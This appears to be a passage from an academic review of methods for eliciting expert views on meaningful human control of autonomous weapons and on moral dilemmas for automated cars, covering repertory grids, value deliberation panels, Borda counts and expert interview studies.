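| Physical to virtual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| High to low moral sensitivity | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

(The paper's text once numbers the mini drone as the third case, but its list and its results put it fourth, as here.)

This expert gave the radar munition and the mini drone the same rating for when control takes place, because in both cases a human sets the target before launch and can't intervene afterwards. Yet the expert considered the munition fairly acceptable and the mini drone wrong. For this expert, at least, the timing of control alone doesn't determine whether a weapon is permissible.

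### What the technique limits and what it costs

*Using repertory grids as a tool for mixed methods research* (Hadley and Grogan, 2022) reports that Kelly wanted his clients to express their views without undue influence from his own. In a repertory grid interview, the interviewer asks for a comparison without supplying the topic or wording of the answer, whereas the Delft questionnaire asked for "moral aspects". The ratings also show how an expert applies a word, which an analyst with only a transcript would often have to guess.

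But the interviewers can influence the answers through their choice of cases. Experts can only name differences that exist among the cases, so if one manufacturer had made all eight systems, nobody would have mentioned manufacturers. Van Diggelen and colleagues chose the cases themselves, asked for comparisons "from a perspective of control in a socio-technical system", and gave the experts a diagram with five perspectives to consider: human, technology, context, organisation and interaction. They also used some loaded descriptions, introducing the radar munition as a "suicide drone" that attacks "kamikaze style".

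The technique is slow. Each of the 12 experts was interviewed for two hours, including about an hour on the grid and 20 minutes of open questions. The analysis was also slow, because no existing software groups constructs from several people in the way the study needed. Hadley and Grogan warn that informants find the grids tiring, make mistakes in the ratings, and often name a second pole that only negates the first, such as "active" and "not active". A questionnaire could reach far more people in the same time, but whoever wrote it would have to know beforehand which contrasts to ask about.

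### From 156 constructs to 17

The experts produced 156 constructs, an average of 13 each. Many had similar meanings but different names, so one researcher proposed a grouping, another refined it, and they repeated this until they agreed. They placed 111 constructs in 17 groups, each with constructs from at least two experts. Another 26 were each unique to one expert, such as established versus unknown military doctrine. The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear and the expert had probably put the point better elsewhere.

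| Shared construct | Poles | Mentions | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low – high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic – kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous – set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual – physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard – easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop – out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
| Military status | Military – civilian | 6 | 0.9 |
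| Situation awareness | Human needs much – little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Distance from operator to system | Close – far | 6 | 0.7 |
| Command abstraction | Precise – open instructions | 6 | 1.0 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal – lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive – sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Little – much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of team – not part of team | 3 | 2.1 |
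| Regulation | Low – high | 3 | 0.6 |
| Predictability of environment | Predictable – unpredictable | 2 | 0.7 |
| Abortability | Always – very limited window | 2 | 0.6 |

Experts mentioned autonomy more times than there were experts because some raised it more than once in different words. Of the 111 constructs, 35 concern interaction between human and machine and only nine concern organisation, although the paper says the constructs were evenly distributed over the five perspectives in the diagram.

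The last column measures how differently people rated the cases on the same construct. For each case *i*, the researchers calculated the standard deviation σᵢ of all the ratings under that construct, then averaged over the eight cases:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i$$

The experts who raised timing of control and embodiment seem to have understood them in much the same way. The two have 12 and 11 mentions, and the standard deviations of their ratings are well below the 1.4 or so that ratings picked at random from 1 to 5 would have.

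Van Diggelen and colleagues identify team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training as the constructs with the most disagreement, but each has only three to seven mentions, so the evidence is thin. The disagreement about autonomy deserves more attention, because autonomy is central to the whole debate and has 16 mentions. Its spread of 1.3 is almost as large as random ratings would produce. One possible reason is that a fire-and-forget munition looks highly autonomous to someone who considers that the operator cannot recall it, but barely autonomous to someone who considers that it only carries out one exact instruction.

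The average spread for team membership, 2.1, is high enough to need a different explanation. With three ratings per case, the spread can't exceed about 2.3, so at least five of the eight cases must have received both a 1 and a 5. It's more likely that the experts were rating different things than that they held opposite views about most of the systems. A Reaper, for example, isn't a member of a team in the way the robot teammate is, but a team of people operates it. Some experts had also named their poles in the opposite order, so the researchers had to reverse those ratings, and a missed reversal would look the same in the data. The second pole, "not part of team", is also a bare negation, which Hadley and Grogan warn against. It could describe a machine that works alone or one that a single person steers.

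### Ratings of moral permissibility

The interviewers added one construct of their own, ranging from morally permissible to morally wrong, to every grid. On average, the experts rated the cogwar agent as the most wrong and the mini drone second, but their ratings varied widely.

The experts gave some of their reasons in answers to the open questions at the end. Several wanted more context, such as how the algorithm had been tested and under what conditions the military would use it. Some thought face recognition too unreliable for a weapon, and others saw no fundamental difference between the mini drone and the radar munition. Some found the prompted robot and the teammate more acceptable because they keep humans closely involved. Others objected that an immoral order could be hard to recognise because these two systems accept such broad instructions.

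Most specialists objected to the cogwar agent because it targets large numbers of citizens, has unpredictable effects and changes how people think. "You cannot mess with someone's brain!" one said. Better control would address the unpredictability but not the other two objections, because an operator who approved every message would still be manipulating citizens.

If every expert rates the same construct, an analyst can also find which of each expert's own constructs are closest to it. *Honey's content analysis technique* (Jankowicz, 2004) describes Peter Honey's method of adding up the differences between the ratings on the two constructs, case by case. A total of 0 means the ratings are identical, and the maximum with eight cases is 32. The analyst also calculates the total with one construct's poles reversed and keeps the lower of the two.

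In the grid above, the ratings for continuous versus prior control differ from those for moral permissibility by 0 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. Random ratings would differ by about 13, or somewhat less after choosing the better direction, so 11 is little evidence that the two are related. The ratings for moral sensitivity, with its poles reversed, differ from the permissibility ratings by only 4. This expert considered a case wrong almost exactly to the extent that they considered it morally sensitive. The match could still be a coincidence of these eight cases, and van Diggelen and colleagues warn against inferring causes from such comparisons.

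According to Jankowicz, the supplied construct should relate directly to the purpose of the study. For this study, a suitable construct would have been something like "under meaningful human control" versus "not under meaningful human control". Honey's method could then have identified the contrasts closest to each expert's own idea of such control. The study used moral permissibility instead, so it shows how experts tell the systems apart and which ones they object to, but not which ones they think humans meaningfully control.

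### How much any two experts had in common

None of the 17 shared constructs came up in all 12 interviews. To measure the overlap, the researchers compared experts in pairs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of constructs that two people share by the number of different constructs they have between them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one expert names autonomy, trust, lethality and training, and another names autonomy, regulation and abortability. They share one of the six distinct constructs they name, so their index is 1/6, or about 0.17. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

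The average pairwise Jaccard index across all 66 pairs of the twelve experts was 0.1755, using a version of the index that also counts repeated constructs. Two experts with 12 constructs each would get that score if they shared between three and four.

The researchers call this value low, but they know of no other repertory grid study that has calculated it, so they can't say whether it is unusual. A score near 1 was unlikely because experts who see different sets of three cases will notice different contrasts, and they stop when they run out of ideas, which may be before they have covered everything they care about. Even the same person would probably not produce the same list twice. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year and found that the pattern of relationships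 between each teacher's constructs was fairly stable, with a coefficient of 0.77. This suggests that grids can capture something lasting, but it doesn't show how many of the same constructs a person would name again. Interviewing the same 12 experts again would give a realistic maximum for the index.

The index also depends on how the researchers grouped the constructs. For example, they kept destructiveness and lethality separate. Merging them would raise the index for any pair of experts in which one had mentioned only destructiveness and the other only lethality. Jankowicz strongly advises having at least two people categorise the constructs independently, agree on new definitions and then repeat the exercise. He reports that agreement of 0.90 is achievable with pools of 200 to 400 constructs. Van Diggelen and colleagues worked towards consensus instead and do not report a figure for agreement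 between coders.

The authors attribute the low overlap to the lack of a shared vocabulary across disciplines. If that is the cause, two philosophers should overlap more than a philosopher and an engineer. The data could be used to test this, since the sample contains 15 pairs of experts from the same field and 51 from different fields, but the paper gives only the average for all 66. The authors have not made the full data public, to protect the experts' privacy, so outsiders can't easily make the comparison.

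### Different views or different words

Low overlap could mean that experts disagree about control, or only that they describe it differently. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, set out four possible relations between the constructs of two experts:

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same words** | Consensus | Conflict |
| **Different words** | Correspondence | Contrast |

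The Jaccard index can't separate these. It counts a shared name as overlap even if two experts apply it to opposite cases. Experts who would sort the cases identically but use different names count as having no overlap, unless the researchers noticed the match when they grouped the constructs.

Shaw and Gaines use the ratings to separate them. In one of their studies, geographers compared techniques for making maps. When expert B rated the techniques on expert A's constructs, without seeing A's ratings, the two agreed closely on only four of the 12 constructs. They disagreed badly about which techniques require a model, and it turned out they meant different things by "model".

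In a second comparison, each expert used their own constructs. Ten of A's 16 constructs closely matched one of B's, some under a different name. For example, the techniques A called "mathematically complex" were roughly the ones B said had a "heavy computing load". The two phrases differ in meaning, but the experts used them to separate the techniques in nearly the same way.

The ratings in the military study also suggest more agreement than the Jaccard index does. Van Diggelen and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on all 156 constructs to find a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in the ratings. Eight cases allow at most seven such patterns, so with random ratings each would account for roughly 14% of the variation. The two strongest patterns accounted for 42% and 28%, a combined 70% that would have been impossible if each expert had sorted the systems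 in a completely different way. The analysis placed the prompted robot close to the teammate, the radar munition close to the mini drone and, less clearly, the cyberattack agent close to the cogwar agent.

Most of the low overlap probably comes from experts using different words and from what happened to occur to each of them during the interview. The experts also applied the word "autonomy" very differently, which is stronger evidence of a real problem because nearly everyone in the debate uses it. This looks like conflict in Shaw and Gaines's sense, although the researchers may also have grouped several distinct ideas together.

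An exchange of grids could settle this, but a full exchange would be exhausting. Each expert would have to make more than 1,100 ratings, scoring the eight systems on about 143 constructs from the other eleven experts. Rating the systems on only the 17 shared constructs would take each expert 136 ratings. Every measure of spread would then include all 12 experts instead of as few as two. This would fit the researchers' suggestion that future studies start from an established vocabulary.

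### From constructs to a design map

The study also aimed to give engineers something they could use. The repertory grid had already served this purpose in product design, where Hassenzahl and Wessler (2000), in *Capturing Design Space From a User Perspective*, used it to learn how people see prototypes that designers have developed in parallel. Van Diggelen and colleagues followed their procedure and then sorted the shared constructs into three kinds of requirement:

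- Functional requirements come from the problem itself or from what the stakeholders want.
- Design requirements come from the engineer's decisions about how to build the system.
- Derived requirements follow from those decisions, and often nobody states them at the start.

The result is a three-layer design map with lines showing which requirements depend on which. In the paper's example, a system used in a covert operation needs low visibility, so it should send few radio signals. It therefore has to act more autonomously, and the operator no longer needs to follow events in real time.

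The researchers did this sorting by hand and acknowledge that some requirements could fit more than one layer. The map contains 15 requirements (six functional, six design and three derived), although there were 17 shared constructs. One of the 15, visibility, isn't among those constructs. Some constructs must therefore have been dropped or merged, and the paper doesn't explain how.

The line from autonomy to the operator's awareness could also mislead an engineer, because a more autonomous weapon may require less from the operator during the attack but more beforehand. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an operator who gives instructions in advance needs a different kind of awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that the machine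 might meet. Suppose someone sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone then flies over a funeral procession that nobody anticipated, the operator may have lost meaningful control. The Harpy, an anti-radar munition, circles for at most two hours, partly so that its operator doesn't have to predict events further ahead, and it isn't meant for use in cities.

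The researchers then plotted the average ratings of the eight systems on the six design requirements. The systems differed a lot, which the researchers take as a sign that engineers have substantial freedom. They concede that some variation was inevitable because they had asked the experts for differences. They had also chosen the systems for their diversity. Engineers can't always combine the options freely. In the covert operation, for example, a system that has to stay silent can't also be under continuous remote control.

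A designer also can't tell from a list of options how much control is enough. Abortability ranges from "always abortable" to a "very limited abort window", but the interviews don't indicate how short the window can be before human control stops being meaningful.

### Control as the question and control as the sorting scheme

The Delft team used meaningful human control as an existing scheme for sorting, while the military study left its meaning open. The experts' contrasts mostly didn't match the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The theory's tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons. None of the 17 shared constructs is about this, although command abstraction and moral sensitivity come close. Training and situation awareness cover part of the tracing condition, but no construct covers its requirement that somebody accept responsibility for the outcome.

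That last gap is surprising, because accountability is prominent elsewhere in the debate. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) identifies five elements of such control in policy documents and official statements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to its target), context control, predictability and accountability. The lack of lawyers in the sample may explain part of the difference. The technique may explain more of it, because it brings out only what distinguishes one case from another. An expert who thinks somebody must answer for each of the eight systems has no reason to mention this when asked how two of them differ from a third. The gap is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and a designer shouldn't conclude from it that experts consider accountability unimportant.

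The open approach also has the opposite weakness, because it lets in contrasts that have little to do with control. Embodiment was the fourth most frequent construct, but having a body doesn't bring a system under human control. A theory would have given the researchers grounds for leaving it out, but it would not have shown them that the experts who used the word "autonomy" meant different things by it. A team that used high and low autonomy as ready-made codes could train its coders to apply them consistently and never discover the difference.

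## Expert panels on an autonomous weapon before and after discussion

The experts in the car and military studies answered alone, so none had to respond to a colleague who disagreed. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) brought specialists together in two online panels in November 2021 for *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*. Each expert ranked the same options before and after discussing values.

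Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts. Fourteen took part, six in one panel and eight in the other. Three were military personnel, and five had experienced war or been in a conflict zone. The researchers dropped two sets of answers, leaving 12, because one participant hadn't filled in the first questionnaire before the session and another had finished the second before the discussion. The workplace percentages they report match a group of 12, with four researchers, three people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two policymakers, two people from industry and one from a non-governmental organisation.

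### Six options for one weapon

In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised explosive devices. An autonomous aircraft with air-to-ground missiles protects them, using software that recognises faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts ranked six options:

- A: The aircraft recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
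- B: It recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: It recognises the weapons and attacks without asking.
- D: It also uses facial recognition to identify all three people behind the rock as members of an opposing group, with 99% confidence, and attacks without asking.
- E: It makes the same identification as in D, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
- F: None of these options is acceptable.

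### The eight steps

The panels followed the value deliberation process. Klara Pigmans developed it in a Delft thesis, *Value Deliberation* (2020), to help people with conflicting views understand each other, whether or not they end up agreeing. Pigmans (2019), in *Group proximity and mutual understanding*, studied its use at a citizens' summit, where many groups deliberated in parallel. It has eight steps:

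1. Draw up the options. Participants normally help with this, but here the researchers had written the options in advance.
2. Give arguments. Each expert listed one advantage and one disadvantage of every option.
3. Rank the options from most to least acceptable.
4. Name the values that matter for each option, and say whether the option promotes or threatens them.
5. Discuss those values as a group.
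6. Rank the options again.
7. Compare and discuss the rankings.
8. Evaluate the process.

Verdiesen and Dignum sent out the questionnaire for the arguments and the first ranking three days before each session. The experts did the remaining steps online. The researchers calculated the group's rankings only afterwards, so in step 7 the experts had to discuss the rankings without knowing the group result.

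The Delft Design for Values Institute recommends a neutral facilitator and groups of no more than ten people. It publishes a toolbox for the process, including the spreadsheet that Verdiesen and Dignum used to combine the rankings.

### How the Borda count combines rankings

The spreadsheet uses a Borda count. In the version used here, an option's score is the sum of the positions that the experts give it, and the lowest score wins. If expert *i* puts option *x* in position *r*ᵢ(*x*), the score is:

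$$S(x)=\sum_i r_i(x)$$

Here is an invented example with five experts and three options:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ask permission | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Attack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

Three of the five experts prefer a warning, but asking permission wins because nobody ranks it last, and the Borda count favours options that everyone can tolerate. If expert 4 changes their mind after a discussion and ranks the options as the first three experts did, warning scores 7 and asking permission scores 9. The lower score wins, so one person's change reverses the group's order.

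### The rankings before and after

Before the discussion, the group's order from most to least acceptable was A, B, E, C, D, F. Afterwards it was A, B, E, D, C, F. Four of the options form two pairs that differ mainly in facial recognition:

| | Recognises weapons only | Also identifies faces |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks permission** | B: second, then second | E: third, then third |
| **Attacks without asking** | C: fourth, then fifth | D: fifth, then fourth |

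The experts found a warning most acceptable, followed by an attack with human permission and then an attack without it. This order was the same before and after the discussion, and it is the study's clearest result. Before the discussion, the group ranked the version with facial recognition lower, both for attacks with permission and for attacks without it. Afterwards, only the two versions that attack without permission (C and D) had changed places, with the facial recognition version now ranked higher.

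The experts disagreed about the 99% figure during the discussion. A computer vision specialist thought it was too uncertain and harder to understand, while military personnel without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. If the military personnel persuaded others, that would explain why D moved up, but it would also mean that the group followed the people who knew less about the technology.

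The ranking doesn't show which options the experts would permit. F is a rejection of all the other options, so an expert who accepted a warning but would never permit an automatic attack couldn't express that by ranking. Every expert could have wanted to ban D, even though it ranked fourth.

The questionnaire may also have influenced the order. In both rounds, the published version of the ranking question lists the options, numbered from 1 to 6, as A, B, E, D, C, F, which is the same order as the group's second ranking. The experts may have seen a different order on screen, but if they saw this one, anyone who left part of the list unchanged moved the group towards that result. Showing each expert a random order would have avoided the problem.

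### Explanations for a changed ranking

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. To show this, they would have needed a comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. One participant did this by accident, by finishing the second questionnaire too early, but they dropped that participant's answers.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what caused the change. The experts may have learned something, and one said that the discussion had changed how she read the options. They may also have conformed to the group. Each completed the second ranking individually, which limits the pressure to conform, but they knew that the group would discuss the rankings afterwards. Thinking about values individually in step 4 could also have had an effect, even without the discussion that followed.

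Mere repetition is also enough to produce a swap like this one. Suppose all 12 experts always put C and D next to each other but have no firm preference between them, so each orders the two by tossing a coin. The group then ties if exactly six put C first, which has a probability of:

$$\binom{12}{6}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{12}\approx 0.23$$

The remaining 77% is split equally between C and D, so if C came out ahead in the first round, D would come out ahead in the second about 39% of the time even without any discussion.

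Most participants said they had not changed their rankings, or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that some changed them unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that people don't remember exactly how they ranked six options some days earlier, and can easily switch the order of two they find about equally bad.

A group ranking can also hide changes in individual rankings. In 2017, six colleagues at a Dutch water research institute used the same process to rank five responses to land subsidence. All six changed their rankings after the discussion, yet the group's order stayed the same. Verdiesen and Dignum give a single order for both panels together, so readers can't tell how many experts changed their minds or whether C and D changed places in both panels.

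A better test would randomly divide participants into four groups, all of which rank the options twice. Between the two rankings, the first group would do nothing, the second would name values individually, the third would discuss the options without mentioning values, and the fourth would discuss values. There are probably too few specialists on autonomous weapons for this, but researchers could first run the test with military cadets or students to find out how much the discussion itself contributes.

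### Delphi and open discussion

Pigmans took the idea of repeated rounds from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, which usually aims for consensus, the experts never meet. A researcher sends each of them a questionnaire, summarises the answers without names, and sends the summary back with much the same questions so that the experts can revise their answers. Two rounds are common, and the experts often finish by ranking the ideas raised.

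Value deliberation drops the anonymity of Delphi and aims at understanding instead of consensus. Direct conversation has a clear advantage when people use the same word differently. The computer vision specialist could explain why 99% was not reassuring, whereas a Delphi summary might report only that opinions on reliability varied. But anonymity protects people from the influence of rank and reputation, which matters on a panel that includes soldiers and officials from one ministry. A junior official may find it easier to contradict a written summary than to contradict a colonel. A panel could combine the two methods by talking openly and then submitting rankings anonymously.

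The different aims also call for different measures. Rankings that move closer together are a sign of success in a Delphi study, but not necessarily in value deliberation, where people can understand each other better and still disagree, or discover that they disagree more than they thought. At a Dutch water board that used the process to discuss medicines in the water system, individual rankings moved further apart after the discussion, but most participants said they had gained new insights. Rankings can't measure understanding. One way to measure it would be to ask each expert to state an opponent's view, and then ask the opponent whether the statement is right.

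Verdiesen and Dignum think the participants gained insight into each other's perspectives, but that opinions for and against autonomous weapons are too far apart for a discussion to produce mutual understanding on the main question. This fits the institute's advice that the process works best when participants are willing to listen and cooperate. Verdiesen and Dignum still suggest holding online sessions before United Nations meetings on these weapons to bring in views from outside the delegations.

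### Values from a ready-made list

In step 4 the experts chose from 16 values. Verdiesen and Dignum based the list on earlier research into how people perceive autonomous weapons, and on suggestions from eight doctoral students and postdocs in a pilot study. They report that the experts highlighted eight values as relevant: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The other eight were fairness, suffering, harm, human dignity, privacy, trust, blame and robustness. They don't report how many experts chose each value, so some of the other eight may have had nearly as much support as some of the highlighted ones.

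Human dignity is a surprising omission from the first group, because it is one of the main arguments against letting machines kill. Some experts evidently had it in mind, since the disadvantages they gave in their own words, before seeing the list, included the dehumanisation of the target. They also included automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The list has no obvious word for this.

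At the end, Verdiesen and Dignum asked which values were missing. The experts named ten:

- distinction, necessity and precaution
- human autonomy, human competences, and the relationship between humans and robots
- accuracy, usability and security
- the mental and emotional health of the troops

The first three are principles of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires, and precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians. The list included only one principle of this kind, proportionality, although Verdiesen and Dignum discuss the other three in their literature review. Distinction matters a great deal for facial recognition, because recognising a face doesn't establish whether the person is a lawful target. The question came after the second ranking, so the experts' answers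 couldn't affect the values they had already ticked.

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that trust in the weapon's decisions is crucial, but trust is not among the eight values they report as highlighted, even though it was on the list. Their evidence comes mainly from the closing discussion, in which one participant argued that AI can make fewer errors than people, and a military participant stressed the need to understand the mission before deciding which technology to use. They also describe option A, the warning, as the most trusted. Trust is a risky goal for a designer, since the military personnel found the system more reliable because of a number that the specialist distrusted. Designers should first aim to make the system trustworthy, and then to help users judge when to trust it.

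Fixed lists give everybody the same words, make answering quick, and let researchers compare options without first coding the answers. But the shared words can hide disagreement. A soldier and a computer scientist might both tick "reliability" for option D, one thinking the option promotes it and the other thinking the option threatens it. The questionnaire asked which they meant, but the published results don't include the answers.

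Open questions bring up values that researchers wouldn't have thought of. The water workshops let participants decide what counted as a value. One participant at the water board named "Gaia", the theory that the Earth is a living organism, which led to a particularly intense discussion. But others wrote whole sentences or worries such as "bad for economy", which somebody then has to interpret. Repertory grids leave even more to the expert, who supplies both the topic and its opposite.

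A sensible compromise is to ask an open question first and show the list afterwards, because people who have seen 16 values find it hard to think of others.

### Experts who revised a list for social robots

In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, a study of robots for healthcare, education and the home, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the literature before consulting experts. They selected 43 papers from 734 records, extracted 235 passages and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values. They then invited fourteen experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology, and six agreed to take part in two online focus groups.

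Abbo and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate four short stories about robots and removed any mention of values. Each session lasted about two hours and had three parts. The experts first read the stories and wrote down the moral values they saw in them. They saw the list from the literature only after this step, and suggested changes to it. Finally, they discussed how the values depend on context, such as who uses the robot and where.

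The revised list has 26 topics under eight values:

| Values from the literature | What happened after the focus groups |
|---|---|
| Connectedness, privacy, welfare | Kept |
| Autonomy | Split into autonomy (freedom of thought) and agency (physical freedom) |
| Equality | Became equity, which allows for people's different needs |
| Honour | Became dignity |
| Kindness | Became virtue |
| Empowerment, truth | Dropped, with their topics moved to other values |

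The changes of wording can affect a design. A robot that treats everyone the same satisfies equality, but it may fall short on equity by failing a child who needs more time to answer. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed increases the patient's agency, while one that nudges the patient to buy its manufacturer's products reduces the patient's autonomy. A designer using the original list might have treated both effects as a question of independence.

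The focus groups added very little new, however. The two extra topics, bias and disclosure of the robot's identity, come from splitting topics already on the list. The experts mostly renamed and rearranged what the literature contained. This could mean that the review had found nearly everything, or that people given a list tend to edit it instead of looking beyond it. The first part of the sessions could help decide between these explanations, but the final list combines the results of all three parts.

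Abbo and colleagues say that their analysis reached saturation, which is hard to establish with two small groups. The literature and the experts were Western, and no children, patients or carers took part. One topic is the humiliation an old person may feel when a robot takes over intimate care. An ethicist can foresee this, but a care home resident would know better whether it is worse than waiting an hour for a nurse.

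### Oversight before, during and after an attack

Verdiesen and Dignum intended the panels' values for the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had set out. It divides oversight into three layers and three phases, which gives nine blocks. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, fills them with the controls that armed forces use for conventional weapons:

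| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: institutions that supervise | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical: people who control the weapon | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical: the weapon itself | Setting for the level of control | Guidance feedback, in some weapons | Battle damage assessment |

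A fully autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. After launch, nobody controls its individual actions, and no independent institution monitors them.

Verdiesen proposes to fill these gaps with the Glass Box approach of Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues, which checks only what people can observe from outside the weapon. Before a mission, the people responsible turn values into norms and norms into testable requirements. They then check whether the weapon meets the requirements. A review afterwards is used to hold somebody to account and to correct the requirements for the next mission. The expert panels supply the values at the start of this process.

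Nobody has yet turned the panels' values into requirements and tested a system against them. The thesis includes a computer simulation of the checks, but for an unarmed surveillance drone, because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on an armed one. Its norms come from existing military rules, such as keeping out of a restricted zone. That norm is easy to test because the zone has coordinates. Proportionality and responsibility are harder to turn into requirements because they have no equivalent of coordinates.

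An invented example in the thesis shows how the review could work. A weapon follows option D and attacks three people. The after-action review finds that the software's confidence was 100% for two of them but only 97% for the third. Auditors discover that the weapon had checked the group's average, which was exactly 99%, instead of each person's figure. The developers correct the requirement, and a committee reviews the weapon's legality before anyone uses it again.

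The example is a good argument for precise requirements, but people discover the error only after the attack. Likewise, people check the simulated drone's flight path by hand after it has landed. Such checks help establish who is accountable, but they don't give anyone control while the weapon is in the air.

Verdiesen accepts this limit and argues that meaningful human control is not enough as a requirement, partly because control usually means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which is impossible once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way. Yet the panels included meaningful human control among the relevant values and ranked every option that leaves the attack to a human above those that don't. Their answers support avoiding the gap in the middle column more than monitoring it.

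Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a manufacturer has followed such advice. *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the secrecy of the design process as a threat to this approach. The panels could discuss an invented aircraft freely, but the requirements for a real one would probably be classified, so the participant from a non-governmental organisation would not see them.

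## Whether car experts keep their moral judgements about crashes

The weapon panels ranked the same options twice, with a discussion in between. A team led from the University of Basel instead changed the facts of a crash to find out when experts on automated cars would change their minds about it.

### Experts who doubt their own moral authority

*Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports interviews with 24 experts working in Switzerland. Nine had programmed the decision-making software of automated cars or developed other parts of the cars. Eight were programmers in automation and control, mostly with experience in transport, and the rest included professors, company leaders and regulators. The team used purposive and snowball sampling, stopped when it judged it had reached saturation, and then did two more interviews to check.

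Each interview lasted about an hour and opened with broad questions such as "Where do you see the main ethical/moral dilemmas arising?" The interviewer then asked who is morally responsible for how a car behaves in a collision, where the experts' own moral views came from, and whether those views would be a suitable guide for programming. One researcher developed codes from three transcripts, discussed the codes with the team, and coded the remaining transcripts under supervision. The paper gives no measure of agreement between coders.

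Twelve experts accepted that programmers, including themselves, carry some moral responsibility, while five said they personally carried none. Only one had thought systematically about the basis of their moral views. Eleven traced theirs to their upbringing, often to parents or religion. Two said their moral views were good enough for programming a car's behaviour in a crash, four were unsure and eight said they were not. One programmer would refuse to program this without clear guidelines. Seventeen wanted an ethical framework to guide them, and eight thought ethicists or philosophers should help write it.

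These experts know a lot about cars, but more than half of those who answered didn't trust their own moral views as a guide to crashes. This is a reason to be cautious about using such views as evidence of what a car should do.

### Two crashes with changing details

Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, draw on 46 interviews from the same project, 24 with Swiss experts and 22 with experts from other countries. Thirty-three of the 46 had direct experience of developing automated cars. The interviewers described two crashes in which somebody dies whatever the car does:

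- A car comes round a blind bend and finds two pedestrians in the road. It has to hit one of them. The expert learns nothing about either, and the interviewer asks what they would want to know before programming the car.
- A boulder falls in front of a moving car. The car can hit it, which kills the passenger, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

After an expert answered, the interviewer changed a detail of the scenario. For example, the car might now have several passengers, or a pedestrian might be pregnant or on the wrong side of the road. The expert then said whether they would keep their answer, and why.

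| Response to the changed details | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their view of both crashes | 8 |
| Changed only on the two pedestrians | 6 |
| Changed only on the boulder | 2 |
| Kept their view of both | 13 |
| Wavered without committing to a new view | 11 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Of the 40 experts who engaged with the question, 16 clearly changed at least one answer, but the line between changing and wavering isn't very firm. The paper's example of wavering is an expert who would save a school bus full of children over one person, then adds that it's "still really hard". A table of quotations includes almost the same words, without the hesitation, as an example of a changed opinion, and attributes them to a different participant.

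The experts gave five kinds of reason for changing or keeping their views, and some gave more than one:

- *Numbers* (17 experts). The car should kill as few people as possible. Participant 14 added a technical argument, that a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's.
- *Rules* (10). The car should keep to its side of the road, even if more people die. Participant 11 feared that programmers who start listing exceptions will never finish.
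- *Responsibility* (10). People who bring a risk onto the road should bear it. Eight experts refused to change their answer about the boulder for this reason, because the passenger chose to travel by car and the pedestrian had no part in that choice.
- *Character* (5). Participant 18 would rather the car hit Charles Manson than Nelson Mandela.
- *Self-preservation* (3). The car should protect its occupants whatever else changes.

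The count for numbers probably includes people who mentioned numbers only to reject them. Participant 36, for example, appears under that heading for saying that medical ethics forbids killing one healthy person for organs that would save ten others.

Milford and colleagues conclude that the experts are broadly utilitarian, with qualifications. But 17 of 46 is a minority, and the team accepts that it can't tell whether numbers matter more to the experts than rules, because each expert heard different follow-ups. The interviewers were also trying to change the experts' minds. An expert who kept a judgement may have had better reasons than one who dropped it, or may just have faced an easier challenge.

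### Professional philosophers and the order of cases

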